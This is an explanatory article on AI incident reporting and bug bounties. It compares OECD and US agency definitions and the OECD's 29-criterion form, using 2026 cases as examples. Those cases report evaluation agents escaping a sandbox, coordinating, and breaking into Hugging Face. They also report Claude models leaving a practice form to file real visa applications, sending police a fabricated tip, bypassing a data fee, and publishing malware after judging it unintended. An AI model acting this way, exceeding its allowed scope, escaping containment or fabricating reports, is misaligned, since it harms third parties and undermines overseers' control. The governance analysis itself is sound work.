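# AI Incident Reporting and Bug Bounties for Undesirable Model Behaviour

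## What an AI incident report is for, and the parts of a reporting scheme

An AI incident report records an event in which an AI system caused harm, or could have. Someone who knows about the event, often the company that built the system or a person it hurt, sends the report to somebody who can act on it, such as a regulator, a public database, the developer, or other companies running similar software. Airlines, hospitals and nuclear plants have used incident reporting for decades. A bug bounty pays outsiders to find bad behaviour in a system before it hurts anyone. Both practices are new in AI. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) reviewed the literature and found that researchers had not agreed on what an "incident" is.

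### The OpenAI and Hugging Face case

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into computer systems. It ran the test in an isolated environment and switched off some of the usual safeguards so that the scores would reflect the models' full ability. On 8 July the models got out onto the public internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into part of the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, they gained access to credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. The models did this while trying to pass the test, and nobody had instructed them to do it.

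Two models took part. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the work. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released publicly on 9 July, while the episode was under way. Both ran as *agents*, AI systems that pursue a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of these agents, each meant to work alone. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 that found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

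Hugging Face noticed the attack first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion by an autonomous agent system and said that the company had gone to the police but did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer concerned about its own data. On 19 July, OpenAI's own alarm went off over unusual activity inside its network. The next day, its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and the two companies concluded that they were probably investigating the same event. OpenAI told the public on 21 July. It also told the European Union's AI Office, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, though it is debatable whether the law required this. Mission Local reported that California considered the case below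 the threshold in its own law.

A monitoring tool had already flagged suspicious network activity on 27 June. Staff traced it to the same kind of evaluation and decided the run could continue. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal server. They took the server offline, and the evaluations resumed on 7 July. OpenAI has since conceded that it could have responded sooner to some early signals. So people inside the company had some of the relevant information almost two weeks before the break-in, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand what it meant.

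### The basic terms

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, defines an *AI incident* as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The break-in at Hugging Face fits this definition. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not. One occurred the same week, when agents planted a doctored software image in OpenAI's own store, where other machines could have fetched and run it. OpenAI found no evidence that any did. Wei and Heim count near misses as incidents, while the OECD treats them as a separate category.

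A *flaw* is a reproducible way in which a model or system behaves undesirably, whether or not it has hurt anyone yet. One candidate is the agents' habit of looking for ways to cheat on tasks that nobody could solve, which Wijk and colleagues found caused much of the activity. In the sequence that Wei and Heim borrow from safety science, a system first contains a dangerous condition, then enters an environment where that condition could do damage, and only then does a near miss or harmful event occur. People who collect only reports of harm therefore learn about a flaw only after it has caused harm.

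The *provider* is the organisation that develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market, and the *deployer* is the organisation that uses it. A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool is a deployer. In July, OpenAI was using the research model, which it had built but never put on the market. Reporting duties that fall on providers do not clearly cover such a model. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Legislators often define frontier models by the amount of computation used in training, which is easier to measure than capability but only a rough guide to it.

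### Events, flaws and tests

Evidence of how AI systems go wrong can come from reports of events, reports of flaws, and developers' own tests. Event reports describe what happened to real people and companies in uncontrolled conditions, but they come late and depend on somebody noticing. Flaw reports come from researchers and users who can make a system misbehave on demand. They can arrive before any harm occurs, but a demonstration gives little idea of how often the misbehaviour will happen in ordinary use.

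Tests are the most controlled of these, and developers can run them before release, when changes are easiest to make. Frase and Dixon, in *AI Incident Collection*, give the usual reason for not relying on tests alone, which is that AI systems may act differently under conditions nobody tested, so people learn much of what they know about a system only after it goes into use.

These boundaries are less clear for agents, and in July a test was itself the incident. Some of the best material on real misbehaviour is in developers' internal records. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models and employed two of the three Hugging Face investigators, documented 44 incidents in a May 2026 report, including escapes from test environments, invented results and attempts by agents to cover their tracks. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*,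 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI contributed their most capable internal models and a good deal of non-public information, so volunteers relying on news reports could not have compiled the list.

Wei and Heim suggest that flaws may need their own reporting channel, because often only specialists can find them and a channel open to every user can fill up with ordinary product complaints.

### How reporting came to AI

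Schemes for AI borrow heavily from older ones. In American aviation, staff have been able to send confidential reports of safety problems to the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1975. AI had nothing similar until the AI Incident Database, a private project that takes submissions from the public. Its founder, Sean McGregor, described it in a 2021 paper. The OECD began work on incidents in 2022, and in 2023 its expert group launched a monitor that crawls the web for news stories. The monitor picked up the July break-in quickly. The OECD's entry, *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), is dated 20 July, a day before OpenAI came forward, and identifies the attacker as an autonomous AI agent.

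Legal duties came next. A Chinese regulation of August 2023 required generative AI providers to report illegal content to the government and to give users a way to report problems. According to the conference version of Wei and Heim (2026), only China, the European Union, California and South Korea had adopted reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI by November 2025.

### Seven design choices

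Proposals for AI incident reporting have tended to lack detail. Wei and Heim reviewed 30 articles on the subject and found that only three addressed every choice a designer has to make. Twenty-one did not discuss whether reporters could stay anonymous, 18 did not say whether reporting would be compulsory, and 14 did not explain what recipients would do with the reports.

Wei and Heim drew up a list of seven choices, which they call dimensions, by studying reporting in nine American industries, from nuclear power to pesticides.

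| Dimension | Options | A concrete choice |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning from past events, or accountability for harm | US states require firms to report data breaches to the attorney general, for accountability |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, third parties, employees, companies or governments; to a company, an agency or a private database | MedWatch, the US drug regulator's system, offers different forms to different kinds of reporter |
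| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | The EU AI Act covers safety and rights under a single duty |
| How far the risk has materialised | Dangerous condition, exposure to an environment, near miss, or harm | Hospitals must report severe incidents to state agencies |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Makers of medical devices must report malfunctions |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential, or fully anonymous | NASA removes identifying details from aviation reports |
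| Action after the report | Sharing, public disclosure, audit, or regulatory action | The US Coast Guard's National Response Center forwards each report to the agencies concerned |

The list describes existing practice. Wei and Heim did not run a cost-benefit analysis, and they acknowledge that another form of governance might achieve the same ends better. The categories can also overlap. Wei and Heim treat security as protecting a system from outsiders and safety as protecting outsiders from a system. By that distinction, the July incident was a security incident for Hugging Face and a safety incident for OpenAI, whose models damaged someone else's property. Officials running separate schemes for the two types could each have assumed that the other was handling the case.

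### How the goal changes the rest

A scheme meant for learning has to make it safe to report mistakes, because the people closest to a mistake know most about it and have the most to lose by describing it. That favours voluntary reports to a body with no power to punish, confidentiality for the reporter, and lessons shared with the whole industry. It also favours collecting reports of near misses and flaws as well as harm, since they are far more common. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 per cent of reported safety incidents hurt nobody, though it is not known whether the ratio in AI is similar. The weakness of a voluntary scheme is that companies can ignore it. Only 23 of some 800 American railway companies joined a confidential scheme modelled on the one in aviation.

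A scheme designed for accountability reverses nearly all of these choices. Reports go to a regulator, the company must file them under its own name, and an audit or penalty may follow. Citizens and other outsiders can still stay anonymous, because they are not answerable for the harm. Mandatory reporting usually covers only grave harm, so what companies report depends heavily on how the threshold is worded. Some American states, for instance, exempted encrypted data from their breach-reporting laws, and companies did not report breaches in which the thieves had also taken the encryption key.

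A reporting scheme can also provide early warning, so that others can protect themselves while the danger is still live. Wei and Heim mostly leave emergency response aside because it calls for a very different design, but the main requirements can be inferred. Reports have to go in before anyone understands the cause. The scheme should cover near misses and security breaches, which would have included the server takeover that OpenAI's responders discovered on 5 July. Since the provider may be the only party that knows of the danger, a voluntary scheme risks leaving everyone else unwarned, and the recipient needs a contact's name and telephone number. The recipient then alerts anyone else who is exposed, and audits and fines come later.

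Wei and Heim discuss a phased duty that suits this purpose. The company must send a short notice soon after discovering an incident, and may amend it as it investigates. The July case supports this approach. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said the models had tried to get the solutions to the test. Five weeks later, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the scoring worked. If OpenAI had waited until it was sure of the motive, its warning would have come too late to be useful. Regulators would encourage companies to wait if they punished honest errors in a first notice.

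Wei and Heim found that reporting schemes rarely aim at both learning and accountability, because an engineer who expects a fine will not volunteer a report. They suggest building separate schemes for the two goals. Separation does not entirely remove the conflict, because the same company holds the evidence and bears the blame. Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that, while drafting, they had considered the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outside investigators in future. They wrote that this affected some of their judgement calls, though they stood by their conclusions.

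### Combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), a paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, proposes a hybrid framework for the United States. The framework combines mandatory reporting by organisations, voluntary reporting, and reporting by ordinary citizens. According to CSET's summary, this is meant to prevent gaps in the data and give a truer picture of trends in harm.

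Which reporting channel works best depends partly on who knows about the incident. A mandate would have covered OpenAI in July, and a voluntary channel would have suited Hugging Face, which was willing to talk but did not have a model developer's duty to report. A citizens' hotline would probably have produced no reports. The hotline would be more useful than the other two when a person's mental health gets worse over months of conversation with a chatbot, because a relative may notice long before the provider does, and the provider's employees may never know.

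Older industries offer some evidence of how much different kinds of reporters contribute. By one estimate that Wei and Heim cite, device manufacturers under a legal duty to report submit about 90 per cent of the reports in MedWatch, so a purely voluntary version would presumably be much smaller. In one study of collisions between aircraft and wildlife, air traffic staff supplied 7 per cent of all reports and added detail to another 7 per cent that had also come from other sources, which is a modest but real gain. Citizen reporting to a government body may contribute less than hoped. In a European Commission poll, consumers with a faulty product told the retailer or service provider 81 per cent of the time and a government agency only 10 per cent. A public hotline for AI would similarly miss most complaints unless the companies that receive them passed them on.

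Having several reporting channels can cause confusion. In American cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies run at least 45 reporting requirements, some of them duplicates. Wei and Heim cite this as an example to avoid, because it makes the data hard to combine and wears out the people who file. CSET proposed a federated system, in which different bodies collect reports to a common standard. It also asked for a standard classification of incidents and a safety board to investigate them. The classification seems more urgent. If OpenAI, Hugging Face and a newspaper reader had each filed a report in July, whoever received them would have needed a way to tell that all three described the same event, and the first report to arrive could not have named the model.

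## How the OECD defines incidents, hazards and degrees of seriousness

Pooling incident reports requires shared definitions, and the OECD published a set in May 2024. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident, a serious AI incident, an AI disaster, an AI hazard and a serious AI hazard. The definitions draw on a survey of more than 30 standards, laws and other frameworks, and on meetings with national delegations and outside experts. Perset and Aranda call the definitions preliminary, and no government has to adopt them.

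All five terms depend on harm. In an incident, harm has happened. In a hazard, it plausibly could.

### The parts of the incident definition

Perset and Aranda define an AI incident as "an event, circumstance or series of events" that leads to at least one of four kinds of harm. The harm must result, "directly or indirectly", from the development, use or malfunction of "one or more AI systems". Nearly every phrase broadens the definition.

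"Development" covers harm that occurs before a system reaches the market. Perset and Aranda give the example of a company that infringes copyright by training a model on proprietary material. It also covers the unreleased research model in OpenAI's July case. "Use" includes misuse, intentional or not. Because development, use and malfunction are alternatives, an incident doesn't require a malfunction. For example, it is an AI incident if a fraudster clones a voice with a tool that works perfectly and the victim loses money.

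The phrase "one or more AI systems" covers harm that arises when AI systems, including agents, interact. The attack on Hugging Face by hundreds of agents can therefore count as a single incident without anyone first working out which agent did what.

The loosest part of the definition is "directly or indirectly". If hospital software ranks a patient as low priority, a nurse follows the ranking, and the patient gets worse while waiting, the event counts because the software contributed to the nurse's decision. Perset and Aranda set no limit on how long such a chain can be or how small the system's part in it can be. Their annex confuses matters somewhat by using the same two words differently, calling harm to individuals direct and harm to a group, society or the environment indirect.

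The table sets out the four kinds of harm, with the stricter version that applies to a serious incident.

| Kind of harm | AI incident | Serious AI incident |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Injury or harm to the health of one or more people | Death, or serious harm to health |
| Critical infrastructure | Disruption of its management and operation | Disruption that is both serious and irreversible |
| Rights | Violation of human rights, or breach of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights | Serious violation or serious breach |
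| Property, communities, environment | Harm | Serious harm |

The annex divides harm more finely, into seven types: physical, psychological, reputational, economic or financial, environmental, harm to the public interest, and harm to human and fundamental rights. Most of these fit easily into the four kinds. Psychological harm, for instance, belongs under health. Reputational harm falls under two kinds, because damage to a person's reputation counts as a breach of rights while damage to a company's counts as harm to property. Hate speech and disinformation go under rights. Election interference counts as disruption of critical infrastructure in countries that class elections as such, and as harm to communities everywhere else, so two national registers could file the same event under different headings.

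The annex lists 11 dimensions of harm. Besides type, they include how many places the harm reaches, whether it is measurable, whether it is reversible, and whether it happens once or accumulates. The paper leaves most of these for later work, which became the OECD's reporting framework of 29 criteria.

### What moves an event up or down a level

Perset and Aranda leave each jurisdiction to decide how grave the harm must be for an incident to count as serious, and death is the only harm that clearly qualifies. They aligned the wording with the draft of the EU's AI Act, including the requirement that a disruption of infrastructure be irreversible. Read strictly, this excludes many disruptions, such as a two-day blackout in a city, although the blackout would probably still qualify as serious because of the harm to people's health or to the community.

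A serious incident becomes an *AI disaster* when it disrupts the functioning of a community or society and may test or exceed that community's ability to cope using its own resources. Perset and Aranda adapted this from the United Nations and Red Cross definitions of disasters in general. Under this definition, whether an incident is a disaster depends partly on the community affected. The failure of one hospital's systems might be a disaster on a small island but a serious incident in a large city with other hospitals nearby.

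An *AI hazard* ranks below an AI incident and is an event, circumstance or series of events that could plausibly lead to one. Hazards include near misses, as well as conditions that are not events, such as a weakness in a system's design, its training or the setting in which it runs. Most of the flaws researchers report are therefore hazards in the OECD's sense. A *serious AI hazard* could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster, and the OECD has no separate term for a potential disaster.

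The scale ignores intent, and it ignores probability once an outcome is plausible. Perset and Aranda describe risk in the usual way, as the likelihood of an event multiplied by its severity, but they grade hazards by severity alone. A remote chance of many deaths is therefore a serious hazard, ranked above a near-certain chance of minor injuries, which is a hazard. Someone deciding what to fix first would need more information than the label gives.

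### Sorting real cases

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published a report on unintended actions by its Claude models, mostly during tests in which the models had access to live websites. The harm in these cases was small or doubtful, so they are good for testing the definitions.

In one test, Anthropic asked an unreleased research model to fill in a practice copy of a US State Department visa application. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the practice copy sometimes failed to load, or the model closed it by accident, and the model then submitted the real form on the department's website. The model filed 20 applications, one in May and 19 in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). The department did not process them because all 20 were incomplete.

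NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* quotes the White House on the October cases as describing "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government systems, and Anthropic as describing "minimal real-world impact". Even if the White House is right about fraud, the visa applications may not be an AI incident under the OECD's definition. Breaking the law counts only if the law protects fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights, which rules about visa applications generally do not. Nobody was hurt and the department kept working. The best argument for calling it an incident is that officials had to spend time on the applications, which is a financial cost to an organisation and so, at a stretch, harm to property.

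Whether it was a hazard is harder to settle. The forms could hardly have hurt anyone, since incomplete applications aren't processed, but the same model in the same test might have completed the next form or found a different one. Perset and Aranda include a system's operating context among the things that can be hazardous, which favours counting the test as a hazard. On that reading, a test that sends a model to the real site whenever the practice page fails is a hazard even if its first 20 results were harmless.

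The false police tip is closer to a typical near miss. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that on 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page concerned an unsolved homicide, and the model used its form to tell the police that it might have information. It claimed to remember a person "matching the description", though the page described no suspect. Philadelphia police later found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam. The tip is a hazard because it could have misdirected the investigation or cast suspicion on an innocent person if it had reached a detective. It is hard to name anyone whose rights it breached, though a reader who emphasises the OECD's treatment of disinformation as a breach of rights might still call it an incident.

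Another case in the same report looks much more trivial but fits the definition of an incident better. A state agency charges for access to some of its data, but its public dashboard gives every visitor a digital token that unlocks the database. Claude Mythos 5, working for an Anthropic researcher, used one of these tokens to get the data without paying. If the agency lost a fee, it suffered financial harm, and the definition sets no minimum amount. It may have lost nothing, since the researcher might not have bought the data. An unpaid fee can therefore rank above a fabricated tip about a murder, because the OECD classifies events first by the harm they caused and only then by the harm they could have caused.

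Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes much clearer cases, in which Claude models gained access to the real systems of three organisations during tests. In one of them, according to The Decoder, 15 real systems ran malicious software that the model had published, and the model took a security company's credentials. This was harm to property, and therefore an incident. People could disagree about whether it was serious, because 15 systems are not many, but losing credentials is a grave matter for a security company.

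The last case is a person whose mental health worsens over months of conversation with a chatbot. The OECD counts this kind of harm, and its definition includes a "series of events", so the harm need not have occurred at a single moment. People will disagree about the cause, because the person may have been getting worse anyway and "indirectly" doesn't specify how much the chatbot must have contributed. If the person dies and the conversations played a part, the case becomes a serious incident, even if the conversations were the same as in a case where the person survived.

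### Defining an incident by what the agent did

A week after Anthropic's report, three US agencies published a definition of an AI incident that does not mention harm. The agencies were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards, the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). NIST knew the OECD's approach well because one of its officials had co-chaired the OECD's expert group on incidents. The definition is in a voluntary document that also sets out ten practices for handling incidents, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that the agencies write "SI", for "super intelligence", because a recent executive order tells federal bodies to use that term for AI.

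In the wording that the National Law Review reproduces, an *SI control incident* occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". The operator must have imposed those measures to define the scope of the task or to maintain human oversight. A *control near-miss* is an event that did not become a control incident but posed a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The agencies' examples include break-ins and agents that move machinery without authorisation, contact outsiders or make payments.

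"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversary directed the agent to act. An agent that obeys a *prompt injection*, a command that an attacker has hidden in material the agent reads, has acted on instructions. The agencies treat a model with a deliberately built-in backdoor the same way. These cases are excluded because they call for a different response. After a prompt injection, an operator can filter what the agent reads and look for the attacker. If the agent exceeded its task uninstructed, there is no attacker to find, and the fault lies in the training, the task or the containment.

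Security staff have long defined incidents by conduct. Under an older NIST definition in the National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary*, a violation of security policy, or an imminent threat of one, is an incident whether or not it does damage. The new definition differs in that the AI system is the source of the violation, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident a computer system is the target. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) had defined "loss of control" as requiring both a failure of human oversight and unintended, potentially catastrophic consequences. The US agencies kept only the first requirement. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, an event can be a control incident even if nobody outside the developer is affected.

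The two approaches often give different results for the same cases. The table also includes the doctored software image that agents planted in OpenAI's own store in July, and a hypothetical case of prompt injection.

| Case | OECD definitions | US agencies' definitions |
|---|---|---|
| 20 visa applications | Hazard, or neither | Control incident |
| False homicide tip | Hazard | Unclear, since no rule forbade submitting forms |
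| Data taken without paying | Incident, if the agency lost income | Unclear, since the action may not be "significant" |
| Malicious software on 15 systems | Incident | Probably a control incident |
| Doctored image in OpenAI's store | Hazard (near miss) | Control incident |
| Mental health worsening over months of chat | Incident, if the chatbot contributed | Neither |
| Agent leaks medical records after a prompt injection | Incident | Neither |

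Hoefer also thinks the visa applications look like a control incident. The operator had confined the model to a practice form, but the model left it.

The malicious software is the hardest case to classify as "uninstructed". Anthropic had told its models to attack simulated computers and had said that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner left the connection open. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* concludes that the model behaved "exactly as instructed, on a false premise". But The Decoder reports that the model had first reasoned that publishing the software was surely not the intended solution, and then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. An agent that recognises a limit on its task and crosses it anyway fits the definition fairly well. The partner's mistake does not rule this out, because the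 agencies' examples include exploiting a weakness that humans introduced by error.

### Objections to both approaches

The OECD's definitions are so broad that they could generate more reports than the collecting body can handle. Incidents include harm that AI systems cause "indirectly", and hazards include anything that could "plausibly" lead to an incident, so almost any widely used system is connected to one or the other. Perset and Aranda reply that each jurisdiction can choose which incidents and hazards to address. That is reasonable for a vocabulary, since a legislature can require reports of serious incidents only, as the EU does with its own definition. But it weakens the paper's other aim of making national systems compatible. If two countries adopt the same five terms but collect reports on different kinds of incidents and hazards, their totals will not be comparable.

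The lack of numerical thresholds causes similar trouble. A company that has to decide quickly whether to call a regulator gets little help from the word "serious", and the US agencies' "significant" is no more precise. Some of the standards in the annex do have grades, such as one for computer equipment that separates slight, moderate and severe injuries. Perset and Aranda reasonably left grading for later because seriousness depends on context. A loss that ruins a household would be negligible to a bank.

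Neither approach settles how to count incidents. The visa applications could be one incident or 20. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, reports that four leading developers disclosed roughly 30 unauthorised actions between July and October, and that the author's own tally is more than 80.

Harm that builds up slowly is a problem for any scheme based on events. Perset and Aranda include the phrase "series of events" in their definition so that small incidents can add up to a serious one, but someone still has to connect them. If a hiring program turns down slightly too many older applicants at 500 companies, each company sees a handful of rejections that look normal, and none of them has an incident to report. Perset and Aranda's definition would cover the pattern once somebody found it, but the control-incident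 definition never would, because the program did what its operators asked.

The main gap in the behavioural approach is that it leaves out most of the harm AI does to people, such as fraud, bad medical advice and biased decisions, because that harm involves no disobedience. Its advantage is speed, because an operator can often spot a breach of its own rules in its logs on the day it happens, without tracing a victim, and can act before anyone is harmed.

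The approach also depends on the operator's rules. In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic's instructions barred the model from creating accounts or submitting anything destructive, but The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* notes that they did not explicitly bar it from submitting forms. The word "implicit" in the definition helps here, because most people would understand without a written rule that the model should not lie to the police about a murder. Still, a careless operator who sets few limits will have fewer breaches to report than a careful one.

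The Mitiga co-founder objects to the exclusion of prompt injection, and points out that the document addresses the organisations that train and test agents, while about half of the incidents affected others. The co-founder sells security to potential victims, but the objection holds regardless, because a company whose records an agent has leaked is harmed no matter who gave the order. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST is considering revising its general guidance on incidents, with one part for cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly a second for misuse, malfunction and unintended actions that may cause harm. The revision would partly answer the objection, and the second part would bring NIST close to the OECD's position.

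The exclusion also makes early reporting difficult, because the reporter must know that no adversary was directing the agent before calling something a control incident. Hugging Face could not have known that when it published its disclosure in July, but it could already see that AI agents had broken into its systems, which is enough to meet the OECD's definition.

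## The OECD reporting framework: its 29 criteria and a worked report

Once an event meets a definition, someone has to record it so that others can compare it with their own cases. The OECD proposed a form for this in early 2025. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out 29 criteria, each in effect a question about the event, the AI system or the person reporting. Anyone, from a ministry to a person harmed by an AI system, can use the form to report hazards as well as incidents.

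### From 88 candidates to 29 criteria

Perset and colleagues started from four existing sources. Three belong to the OECD: a 2022 framework for classifying AI systems (37 criteria), a portal for product recalls from 47 jurisdictions (16 criteria), and the monitor that gathers AI incidents from the news (27 criteria). The fourth is the AI Incident Database, whose editors use two classification schemes, with 70 and 18 criteria. These counts add up to 168, so some criteria must have been merged or dropped to produce the list of 88 candidates, a step the paper does not describe.

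The OECD then put a criterion on the form if it appeared in at least three of the four collections. Ten did, including the country, the sector and the groups affected. The OECD added 19 more, which Perset and colleagues call complementary, because they supplied essential information that the first ten missed. These include details about the person reporting and a figure for the amount of harm.

Anyone with the four collections could check the first rule, but the second, on which about two thirds of the form depends, is a matter of judgement. The first isn't quite neutral either. Most of the collections are the OECD's own. The recall portal covers faulty products in general, so a question about training data, for example, could hardly recur unless all three of the other collections included it. The rule therefore favours general questions, such as where something happened.

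| Dimension | Candidates | Kept | What the kept criteria cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident metadata | 14 | 9 | Title, description, link to the AI system, submitter, date, country, supporting material, system name, organisations |
| Harm details | 17 | 4 | Severity, type of harm, amount of harm, unintended or wrongful use |
| People and planet | 10 | 3 | Groups affected, effects on human rights, relevant OECD AI Principles |
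| Economic context | 11 | 4 | Industry, business function, critical infrastructure, breadth of deployment |
| Data and input | 10 | 1 | Any link to the training data |
| AI model | 15 | 3 | Any link to the model, usage rights, interaction between AI systems |
| Task and output | 5 | 2 | The system's task and its level of autonomy |
| Other information | 6 | 3 | Action taken, steps to reproduce the event, anything else |

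The technical questions were cut most heavily. Only four of the 25 candidates on data and models remain, and one of those concerns licensing. That makes sense for a form open to the public, since few people outside a developer know what data a model was trained on. But an engineer looking for the cause of a failure will find little useful information in a report.

Seven criteria are mandatory: the title, the description, the link between the system and the incident, the submitter's details, supporting material, severity and type of harm. "Mandatory" means only that a report is incomplete without them. The date, the country, the name of the system and the organisation behind it are optional. This makes sense for some of them. Hugging Face, for example, could not have named the model that attacked it when it disclosed the attack in July. Making the date optional is harder to defend, because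 almost every reporter knows at least roughly when something happened, and a recipient with three reports of one event would look at the dates first.

Ten of the 29 criteria let the submitter pick more than one option from a menu, six are tick boxes with room for a short explanation, and six are open text. Two, breadth of deployment and level of autonomy, allow only one choice. The remaining five take a date, uploaded files and links, or a mixture of menu and text. Perset and colleagues prefer fixed options where possible because they make reports easier to compare.

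Severity is one of the menus that allow several answers, even though its options form a scale from hazard to disaster. A submitter could sensibly tick "incident" for the harm that happened and "serious hazard" for the worse harm that might have followed. The paper doesn't say whether the OECD intended this. Anyone adding up the answers would count such an event twice.

### How a system can be linked to an incident

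A separate annex sorts the links between an AI system and an incident into six categories, three of them direct. The system is the *direct cause* if its malfunction or wrong output is the main reason for the incident, as when a self-driving car misreads road signals and crashes. It is a *contributing factor* if it plays a secondary part, as when traffic software adds to congestion during an emergency. *Failure to act* covers a system that misses something it was supposed to catch, such as a suspicious payment.

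The indirect categories focus more on people and rules. *Human error* covers mistakes by developers, operators and users, such as a data scientist training a model on flawed data, an operator misreading its recommendations, or a driver blocking a lane change meant to avoid a collision. *Failure to comply with legal frameworks* applies when a system works as intended but breaks the law, for example on data protection. *Overreliance and intentional misuse* share a category, so a doctor who accepts a diagnostic tool's wrong suggestion is grouped with someone who uses facial recognition to watch people without their consent. This pairing looks like a mistake, because the doctor needs better training or a better tool, and neither would prevent deliberate misuse.

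Submitters can tick every category that applies and add their own. They will often need to tick more than one, because the categories overlap. The doctor's case, for example, also involves an erroneous output, which is part of the description of a direct cause.

All six categories are better suited to tools than to agents. If an agent takes a step that nobody asked for, the nearest category is "direct cause", which also covers a camera that misreads a sign. This would make the control incidents that the US agencies defined in October 2026 hard to pick out from completed forms.

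### Filling in the form for the Philadelphia tip

The false homicide tip of July 2026 is a good test of the form because both the company and the police have described it. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the tip arrived at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July. In it, Claude Haiku 4.5 asked the police to get in touch if the tip was relevant, but left the name and contact fields blank. The tip went to spam, and the police did not explain why.

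An outside researcher working from published accounts might give these mandatory answers.

| Mandatory criterion | Answer |
|---|---|
| Title | AI model sends false tip about an unsolved homicide to Philadelphia police |
| Description | During an automated test on randomly chosen live web pages, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a police tip form and claimed to have seen someone in the area. The tip went to spam. |
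| Link to the AI system | Direct cause; human error, because the test instructions left form submissions open |
| Submitter | Independent researcher with partial knowledge and no role in the event |
| Supporting material | Anthropic's report of 9 October 2026; the police department's statement |
| Severity | Hazard |
| Type of harm | Public interest; reputational (both potential) |

The supporting material is easy to find in this case. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) is public, but it leaves out some detail, partly because the company did not want to expose weaknesses in other organisations' systems. The police have not said which homicide the tip concerned. A submitter from Anthropic could attach the transcript of the test, and one from the police could attach the tip.

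Several optional answers are just as easy. The event happened on 18 July 2026 in the United States, and Anthropic developed and ran the system. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes Claude Haiku 4.5 as a small, fast model, particularly good at coding and using computers. The best choice for autonomy is the highest level, "human-out-of-the-loop", since the reports don't mention anyone approving the submission. The researcher could tick both ceasing and prevention under action taken, because Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia* (2026) reports that Anthropic ended the testing process and added a validation step for future tests.

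Other optional answers depend on whose perspective the submitter takes. The business function was research and development for Anthropic, but a service to citizens for the police. The deployment was small if the question refers to the test, but wide if it refers to the model, which Anthropic had released the year before. The form has no rule for choosing, so a clerk in Philadelphia and an engineer at Anthropic could both answer truthfully and produce records that look like different events.

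The task menu includes chatbots, forecasting and content generation, but not operating a website, so "content generation" plus "other" is probably the best answer. The form also has an open field for steps to reproduce the incident, which is awkward here because repeating the incident exactly would send the police another false tip. Anyone trying to reproduce it would need a copy of the site, and the model might behave differently there.

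The tick box for incidents linked to the AI model also needs some thought. The Los Angeles Times reports that Anthropic attributed most of the October cases to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't finish a task. In the Philadelphia case, nothing had blocked the model. It was free to choose its own example task and chose a bad one. A submitter who copied Anthropic's general explanation into the form would probably record the wrong cause.

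### Three answers that could have gone the other way

Severity depends on whether the tip did any harm, and comparable entries in the OECD's monitor support either classification. OECD's *AI-Generated 'Homeless Man' Prank on TikTok Triggers Emergency Calls and Police Warnings* (2025) describes people using AI-generated images to fake home invasions, and counts distress and wasted police resources as indirect harm. By that reasoning, the Philadelphia tip would have been an incident if it had wasted an hour of a detective's time. Another entry, however, classes an AI feature in limited testing as a hazard because it had not yet caused harm.

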